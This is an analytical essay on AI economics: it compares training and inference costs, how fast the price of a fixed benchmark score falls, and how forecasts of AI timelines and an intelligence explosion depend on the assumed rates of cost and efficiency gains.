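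Some developers also use more training computation than a given ability requires, because a smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut the computation for each use about tenfold. Suppose training costs $1 million and running the model will cost $100 million over its life. Spending $10 million to $100 million on training would cut the running cost to $10 million, for a total of $20 million to $110 million instead of $101 million. In this example, the longer training could save up to $81 million or add up to $9 million, but it would look like a loss of efficiency in either case if only training computation were recorded.

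## The price of running AI models

Developers pay for a training run once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Inference prices are easier to observe than training costs because most developers publish them. These prices are per token, but most forecasts need the price of a given result.

### Tokens, scores and tasks

Developers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output), including any reasoning it writes before answering. An analyst can add up these charges for a whole benchmark and find the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which gives the fixed-performance price. A business is more likely to need the price of finished work. If the token counts are averages per attempt,

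cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / success rate

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task if it uses more of them. Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The o4-mini run cost about three times as much, which implies that its tokens cost about a third as much as GPT-5.2's. A forecaster who compared only token prices would have seen them roughly triple, even though the cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds.

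The table shows September 2026 test results from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | General score | Cost per general task | Coding score | Cost per coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 47 | about $2 | 55 | about $6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $3.26 | 62 | $7.09 |
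| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | $7.63 | 62 | about $12 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same token prices and scores, but Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much per general task because it writes 78,000 tokens, compared with Astra's 27,000. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a coding task costs only about 15% more with Astra because it uses a third as many tokens.

Artificial Analysis averages costs over all the tasks in its index, including those the model fails. If the coding scores were success rates, a completed coding task would cost about $11 with either OpenAI model and $19 with Fable 5.1.

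### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast prices had fallen for models that matched earlier record scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it listed the models that reached it at a lower token price than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

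The highest and lowest rates are each based on few prices. The 900-fold rate, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, comes from four prices over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 9-fold rate, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test, comes from six prices over 18 months. The trends are also not independent, because one small model, Phi 4, supplies the last price in 9 of the 21. If Phi 4's benchmark scores overstate its usefulness, all nine rates are too high.

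*The Price of Progress* combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It then estimates

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂t

Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, s is the model's score as a fraction, and t is time in years. The transformation of s stretches scores near 0 and 100%, where another percentage point usually takes more computation. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main results exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price, since few buyers would choose it.

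| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5 to 26 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarises these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The software estimate uses only 13 best-value observations, and its interval includes a rise in prices.

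The paper gives three reasons why its rates are lower than Epoch AI's. It measures the price of whole benchmark runs, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Its data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. It also covers almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI's own checks weaken the first two explanations. When it calculated the cost of whole runs, the declines were similar to those in token prices. The two measures differed most in a case where one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. When it dropped prices from before 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so the early period was not the fastest. Still, Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, and its data end in February 2025, after which prices may have fallen more slowly.

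How the studies select models probably explains much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI starts each trend with a model that has just set a record, when its price is likely to be high, and follows only new record-low prices. *The Price of Progress* fits one rate to models of very different ability. When it divides them by GPQA score, prices fall 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. Forecasters should therefore avoid applying a rate measured on recently achieved abilities to old ones. Denain, who works at Epoch AI, considers its 2025 figures poor evidence for a general rate, partly because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks.

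### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Prices can fall partly because sellers accept lower margins. To exclude this effect, *The Price of Progress* looks separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Because many companies can sell access to the same model, its lowest price should be close to the cost of running it.

Among best-value open-weight models, the price of achieving a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. The paper divides these figures by 1.43 to remove hardware progress, which leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year for algorithmic progress, defined broadly to include better data and distillation. The divisor is based on treating a 30% yearly gain in computation per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. The correct divisor is 1.3, which gives about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 1.49 gives 3.1-fold, so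 both results stay close to the rounded figure of three.

The choice of models matters much more. If the regression includes every open-weight model, the yearly decline on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2-fold before any adjustment for hardware, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. After the adjustment, no decline is left to attribute to algorithms. The paper reasonably explains that developers design many models for speed or for other abilities, and these look inefficient on a science test. But this means the threefold rate describes the best model for one purpose at each date, and a company that needs many abilities at once may see a slower decline.

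How much competition contributed is also uncertain. The overall decline for best-value models is 1.15 times the open-weight decline on GPQA Diamond but 2.5 times on AIME. Some of that difference could come from technical advances that developers of closed models kept to themselves, and the method would count those advances as competition.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had earlier tried to remove the effect of hardware progress in another way, by comparing what providers charged for old and new models on nearly the same date, when all of them ran on current chips. The price of a fixed level of ability fell 3- to 12-fold a year across open-weight models, depending on the statistical method. They stress that savings from competition end when prices reach costs, while technical progress can continue for longer.

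Hardware prices can also push inference costs up for a time. The data in *The Price of Progress* end before chip rents rose in 2026. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year while the rent for an H100 rose 35%, the inference costs of a company renting that chip would fall by a factor of only 2.2.

### Why the best models stay expensive

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divides models by price and finds very different trends in the three groups.

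| Group | Price per million input tokens | Halving time | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.5 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.6 years | 3% |

The trend for flagship models is based on only 12 prices and accounts for almost none of the variation in them. Du attributes this largely to reasoning models, which entered the market at far higher prices than other models.

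Du's halving times are a poor guide to how fast the cost of a given ability falls, because Du does not hold ability constant. Grouping models by price also hides some of the decline. If a flagship model's price falls from $6 to $4, it moves into the middle group instead of lowering the flagship trend. Du also applies the group boundaries inconsistently. The middle group's fitted curve starts at about $61, and its examples include GPT-4 at $30, which Du elsewhere calls a flagship. Du reports that the price of a token fell 600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and the far more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, or almost fourfold a year, which is much faster than the trend in any of the three groups.

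The price lists of late 2026 nevertheless show the contrast between price levels and the price of ability. The next table averages input and output prices, giving input three times the weight of output, as Epoch AI does.

| Model | Date of price | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $16 |
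| GPT-6 Sol | Autumn 2026 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Autumn 2026 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | August 2026 | $0.17 |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's price list and the DeepSeek figure from Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth below those of Fable 5.1. Between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, the price of a leading model's tokens fell by only about 20% a year. Cheap tokens cost about the same as they did in early 2025.

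Buyers have gained mainly from better models at similar prices, as in Zhu's data. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on its general index at a third of the cost per task.

Token prices for frontier models have fallen gradually, but the models use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* estimates, from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, that the cost of running each benchmark with the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

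Some of the measured progress comes from spending more to run the tests. Among best-value models, GPQA scores improved about half as fast when the regression held the cost of the test constant. On the mathematics and software tests, progress was 15% to 19% slower with cost held constant.

### Which savings can happen again

The more parameters a model uses, the more arithmetic a chip must do and the more data it must read from memory to produce each token. Distillation reduces the number of parameters, and developers can reduce it again with better teacher models or techniques, but Denain suspects that models below some size cannot have strong general abilities. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they may perform less well than their benchmark scores suggest.

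Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about 18 times less arithmetic than a model that uses all 671 billion. It saves less arithmetic compared with an equally capable model that uses all its parameters, because a 671-billion-parameter model of that kind would probably perform better than DeepSeek-V3. Developers can gain from switching to a sparse design only once. They can then make models sparser still, but the chips must hold all the parameters in memory, including the idle ones.

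Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 lets a chip read a model four times as fast, but this speedup is largely one-off, like the gains in chip speed from lower precision.

Batching, or serving many users at once, can lower costs further. At $5.50 an hour, a B200 chip that reads a 100-gigabyte model 80 times a second, once for each token, would cost a single user $19 per million tokens. If 50 users share each reading, the price falls to 38 cents. Adding users stops lowering the cost when the chip reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed or of its memory for the users' conversations, so a provider that already fills its chips has little left to save from batching.

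Caching matters most for AI agents, which reread much of the same text at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 100,000 tokens each time would reread five million tokens in total. These would cost $40 at Fable 5.2's normal input price, but $1 at its cached-text price of 20 cents per million, plus the charge for storing the text. Once a provider has cached all the repeated text, it can only cut the cost of new tokens.

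Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Reasoning can keep getting shorter as long as models learn to do more with each token, though a task that requires many actions will still need many tokens.

Cutting margins lowers prices only once, and subsidies can be withdrawn. In January 2025, DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because otherwise no firm could have sold a reasoning model at DeepSeek's price and made a profit. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek did make a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run. OpenAI described the price of GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional and guaranteed it only until 21 November 2026. A forecaster who fits a trend to promotional prices may be projecting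 a temporary discount into the future.

### Is the cost of longer reasoning permanent?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress in AI has created a cost that developers can't spread over more users. Reinforcement learning enabled models to benefit from much longer reasoning. In an early example, it added about 1% to training costs, but most of the improvement came from using roughly 30 times as many tokens per answer, which users have to pay for each time.

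Ord expects this dependence on longer reasoning to continue because more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Training therefore adds about half as many points for the same multiple of compute, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much.

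Increasing reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of total training. Once it uses as much computation as the main training run, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that leading developers were close to this point.

Denain agrees that longer reasoning is expensive at first but doubts that it will stay so. The cost of reaching a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models catch up, reasoning gets shorter and chips improve. In the FrontierMath example, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At these rates, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

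Denain also questions the figure of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and better reinforcement learning methods may since have made training more productive. These points weaken Ord's estimate of how much training could replace longer reasoning, but users still pay for reasoning at every use.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different buyers. A company that wants to automate a task today's best models can already do may need to wait only a year or two for a much lower price. A company that always wants the best model will keep paying for long reasoning, because developers move to harder tasks as the old ones become cheap. Denain's rate is therefore suited to forecasting how an existing ability will spread, while Ord's argument is relevant to how expensive a new ability will be when it first arrives.

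Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines this initial cost for software tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the number of hours a human would need to do it.

| Model | Conditions | Cost per human hour of work |
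|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its most economical | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near its longest tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | At its most economical | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks of an hour and a half | $350 |
| Human engineer | At best | $120 |

At $350 an hour, an o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs $525. Half the attempts fail, so each completed task costs about $1,050, compared with $180 for a human engineer. The same model can therefore be cheap for short tasks but uneconomic for the longest ones it can manage.

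Ord reads the data as moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks. The sample is small, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models seem to be estimates and may be several times too high. Ord also compared cost with task length instead of release date, so the analysis does not measure how fast hourly costs change over time.

### What nineteen months of prices can support

The data in *The Price of Progress* cover nineteen months. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score kept falling fivefold a year, a workload that cost $1 million in late 2025 would cost about 10 cents in late 2035.

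Farmer and Lafond's error formula, K²(τ + τ²/m), shows how uncertain that forecast is. Here m, the length of the price record in years, is 1.6. Dividing the same nineteen months into weekly prices would not make the estimated drift more precise, since it depends only on the first and last price. The volatility K is harder to choose. A value of 0.40, close to that of computer memory chips, is probably too low for prices that fall this fast. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between volatility and the rate of decline gives about 1.24, although they estimated it from technologies that mostly improved far more slowly.

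| Years ahead | Typical error, K = 0.40 | Typical error, K = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 5 |
| 2 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 14 |
| 5 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 280 |
| 10 | Factor of 30 | Factor of about 40,000 |

With the lower volatility, the one-standard-deviation range for the $1 million workload in 2035 runs from about a third of a cent to $3. With the higher volatility, the upper end is about $4,000. Correcting for autocorrelation and for estimating K would widen both ranges.

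The regression leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about volatility. Its 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year. If the true rate were constant and within that interval, the workload would cost between a few thousandths of a cent and about $130 in 2035, a range of more than a millionfold. The record is a useful guide for a budget one or two years ahead, but a much weaker one for 2035.

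## How AI timelines change with the assumed rate

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly any mental work as well as people can. Many timelines depend on an assumed cost decline because they estimate when a developer could first afford to train such a system. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

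Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective essay, argues that by 2026 this looked about twenty years too late, and attributes most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's model looks for the first year in which

spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

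The left side is the effective compute of the largest affordable training run. Nobody knew the value of the right side, so Cotra weighted several guesses from biology by plausibility, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The model gave a 46% chance that a developer could afford enough computation by 2050.

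The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar collected Cotra's reasons for the other inputs in a comparison. For hardware, Cotra had to choose between a slow trend from 2008 to 2018 and a faster one that had lasted much longer. Cotra thought the recent decade was a better guide to the near future but too short to extrapolate over several decades. The forecast also included a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for AI, with threefold from more efficient communication and twofold from lower precision. Cotra considered the hardware price estimates the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but they turned out fairly accurate.

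Cotra's spending forecast started from the budgets of large technology companies. The cost of the largest training run would double every six months to reach $1 billion in 2025, then about every two years to reach $100 billion in 2040. Its growth would eventually slow to that of the economy, about 3% a year, and it would never exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP. For comparison, the Apollo programme's four peak years together cost about 3.6% of one year's American GDP.

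For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. A colleague's summary of an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than in the image study because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but could not measure progress towards a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. Cotra's halving times ranged from about 2 to 3.5 years. They were longest where the biological comparison implied a low computing requirement, which would leave less room for improvement.

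This is a gain of roughly 30% a year, compared with 68% in the image study. Cotra acknowledged that the basis was weak, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the rate.

### What the retrospective found

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of a related model with newer data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also uses this comparison to evaluate Cotra's report. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines physical computation and algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation in the largest training runs alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made it about three times as efficient each year.

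Cotra's rates for spending and hardware prices were close to the later data. Longer training runs, which the report had left out, added a little. Algorithmic progress was about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. On a log scale, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra's downward adjustment was only part of the problem, because effective compute would still have grown only about 4.7-fold a year at the image study's unadjusted rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the rest to the study's choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

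According to the essay, the training requirement is about twelve orders of magnitude above 2020's largest training run. The table shows how many years it would take to close that gap and two others if growth were constant.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 9 orders of magnitude | 12 orders | 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's expectation) | 16 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 4.7-fold (image study's rate, unadjusted) | 13 years | 18 years | 22 years |
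| 10.7-fold (later data) | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |

At the middle distance, the growth rate Cotra expected gives a date in the early 2040s, while the rate from later data gives one in the early 2030s. Cotra's actual median was later than the early 2040s because growth in the model slows, partly as spending approaches its ceiling.

The corrected rate is uncertain too. The threefold algorithmic gain is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose 95% interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take 15 years at the low end of that interval and 9 at the high end. Part of the algorithmic gain may also depend on training runs continuing to grow.

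Cotra gave readers a tool for changing the inputs, so they could have seen how much the algorithmic rate mattered. But the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the hardware and algorithmic rates as single values instead of distributions. Using distributions would have helped only if they were wide. In logarithms, threefold progress a year is about four times as fast as Cotra's 30%. A range from half to double Cotra's logarithmic rate would have reached only about 1.7-fold a year, the figure from the image study.

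### Davidson's model and Crox's corrections

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 report, also for Open Philanthropy. His model relies on an "effective FLOP gap". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines this as how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. As developers cross this gap, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson assumed that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the model's central run reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

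In this model, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast research effort grows. Each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if effort grows by a factor of h each year, efficiency grows by a factor of h^1.25. Davidson's original figures imply an efficiency gain of about 24% a year. Crox kept the exponent but raised h to 2.4, which gives the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI had estimated. Together with faster growth in training computation, this made effective compute grow about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

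Crox also lowered the training requirement. He judged that the best AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to full automation would take six orders of magnitude more training compute, so Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
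| Davidson's original inputs | around 2040 |
| Faster growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate was about 2030 because it averages central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, two of which assume that growth will slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but in Crox's results those figures alone move the date only to late 2034.

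### Does the training requirement matter more?

One critic of the comparison with Cotra's inputs argued that the training requirement is by far the most important and most subjective input. If only that distribution is changed, to one the critic considered reasonable, Cotra's median moves to about 2030. Crox's results give this some support, because lowering the requirement moved Davidson's date by about eight years, while faster growth rates moved it by only five or six.

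*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the highest and lowest biological guesses roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, which is based on a human brain that plans over hours to days, hardly changes Cotra's result. This is a good answer to complaints about the stranger guesses, such as the one based on evolution, but it does not show that the brain is the right comparison. Crox's lower requirement comes from a different kind of evidence.

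An error in the requirement or the starting cost shifts the date less when progress is fast. An error of one order of magnitude shifts it by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth, but by one year at 10.7-fold. This is why Crox's two changes together bring the date forward by about eleven years, less than the sum of their separate effects.

Forecasters can correct an error in the assumed rate more easily than an error in the training requirement, because new data on prices, spending and efficiency arrive every year, while nobody can check the training requirement directly until someone builds the system. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a faster rate for image models appeared two years after Cotra's report.

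### The tournament's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its questions about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers closely matched Cotra's inputs.

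Hadshar and colleagues put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left the training requirement unchanged. The model then gave a 35% chance that a developer could afford transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, which moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect, though slower declines in hardware prices also had a large one. Cotra assumed that spending would double every 2.5 years after 2025, growing about a thousandfold by 2050. Even with the tournament's most aggressive inputs, it doubled only about every six years, growing 18-fold over the same period.

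The spending forecasts soon proved wrong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024. Under the most aggressive inputs, the largest run of 2025 would cost about $70 million, but GPT-4.5, released early that year, cost an estimated $400 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was probably too high, though by a smaller factor.

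Five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty hardware figures, and many participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so most predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Some participants also argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. In their defence, they made their final forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the public knew much about GPT-4.

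The superforecasters did not predict 2090 themselves, and they gave even later dates when the organisers asked them directly. The algorithmic input is also weakly supported, because the question covered image classifiers only up to 2030 and the model extends the answer to 2100. The exercise is more useful as a sensitivity analysis than as a forecast. It shows that plausible-looking rates from experienced forecasters can delay the result by four decades, even with the same training requirement.

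### When the rate decides whether progress accelerates

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, examines whether AI research could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing, which Tadepalli calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. In the model, this requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of computation on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back the rest, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

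The efficiency condition is a ratio of two yearly growth rates, both in logarithms:

growth in efficiency / growth in research effort > 1

If the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort is above one, doubling the total research effort more than doubles the work that the same chips can do. That is enough to supply the next doubling of effort, so progress speeds up. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and growth in research effort at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies. These estimates give a ratio of 1.07, so efficiency growth 7% lower would bring it just below one.

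The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column of the table shows the ratio each estimate would give by itself.

| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly gain | Logarithmic rate | Weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training of image models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
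| Training gains that hold at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the price data half the weight because the model concerns the efficiency of running AI, not of training it. With equal weights, the ratio would be 0.92 and the central estimate would not meet the condition. Without the lowest estimate, the ratio would be 1.26.

The capability condition looks easier to meet. It is based on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months on METR's tests. The central estimate of the growth rate is 3.45 times the required rate.

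Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws of the model's six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth (above about 3.6-fold a year) and in essentially none of the slowest fifth (below about 1.9-fold).

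Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, because the efficiency rate needed for an explosion depends on the other inputs, especially the growth of research effort.

The 49% figure is the share of draws from distributions Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and that the model may be wrong. For example, the model leaves out the computation researchers need for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. It also leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions, and it cannot represent full automation of research.

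The 45% likewise depends on how wide a range Tadepalli gave each input. In the simulation, the logarithmic growth of research effort ranges from 0.64 to 1.15. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If that were the right measure of effort, the ratio would be 4.4, and the choice of measure would matter far more than it does in the simulation.

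The simulated range for efficiency, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, leaves out some serious estimates. Its width reflects the average uncertainty within the four sources but not the disagreement between them. The 1.09-fold estimate therefore lowers the average, but the simulation almost never draws a rate that low, even though the estimate describes the gains that would remain if training runs stopped growing. Drawing each rate from one of the four sources, chosen in proportion to its weight, would barely change the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition. By a rough calculation, it would be 57% instead of 56%. Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole, tenfold a year, is also outside the range and would give a ratio of 2.7.

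### A model that fits the requirement to current trends

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses Cotra's and Davidson's models as predecessors. The group's model still measures progress in effective compute, but the group estimates the required amount from trends in what AI systems can do, not from the human brain. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

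By the summer of 2026 the group was using three trends. The original model relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The update added the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight.

In a simplified version of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If it doubled every 3.5 months, this would take 15 months. If the doubling time stayed at five months but engineers were currently only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take almost four years.

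This approach makes the forecast date much less sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency growth. Suppose the gain from AI doubles every five months. A forecaster who believes effective compute grows tenfold a year will infer that each doubling needs 2.6 times as much effective compute, while one who believes it grows fourfold will infer 1.8 times. Both will predict that the next doubling takes five months. Cotra's model lacked this adjustment because its training requirement came from biology and did not change with the assumed rate.

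The protection lasts only while effective compute keeps growing at the same pace. If the supply of chips slows, or AI speeds up research, the forecaster must know how much past progress came from chips and how much from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project found a related problem in its own model. An earlier version estimated recent growth in effective compute as if only humans had done the research, so it underestimated both the growth and the requirement. It then included AI's help when projecting future growth, which would have made the forecast dates too early.

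New evidence has also changed the forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the model's release. The group's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts exclude delays from government intervention.

In the summer update, the three trends gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although one of them had already seen the output of the simplified uplift model. A reader of the retrospective on Cotra's report similarly suggested that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input to keep the date reasonable.

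## Evidence that would support a sharp drop in cost

The timeline models mostly extend existing trends, even when they use different estimates of how steep those trends are. Some forecasts, however, hold only if a cost falls much faster than its past record suggests, so the forecaster has to show what will cause the faster decline.

A drop in cost can reasonably be called sharp if it takes the cost at least two typical errors below its forecast, using Farmer and Lafond's formula for the size of a typical error. The more erratic the cost has been, the larger the drop must be. With a record of 20 yearly changes, the price of solar modules would have to fall by about a third in one year to qualify. The price of achieving a fixed score on an AI benchmark has fallen about fivefold a year, but the record covers only nineteen months. That price would have to fall 14-fold in a year if its volatility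 is 0.40, and about 120-fold if its volatility is 1.24.

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a cost will fall at least two standard deviations below its forecast in about one year out of 44 by chance alone. Someone who looks through enough technologies will therefore find a few sharp drops that have no special cause.

### How often trends break

The research group AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the height of buildings, for sudden jumps in technological progress (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers called a jump large if it put a trend at least 100 years ahead of schedule, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps.

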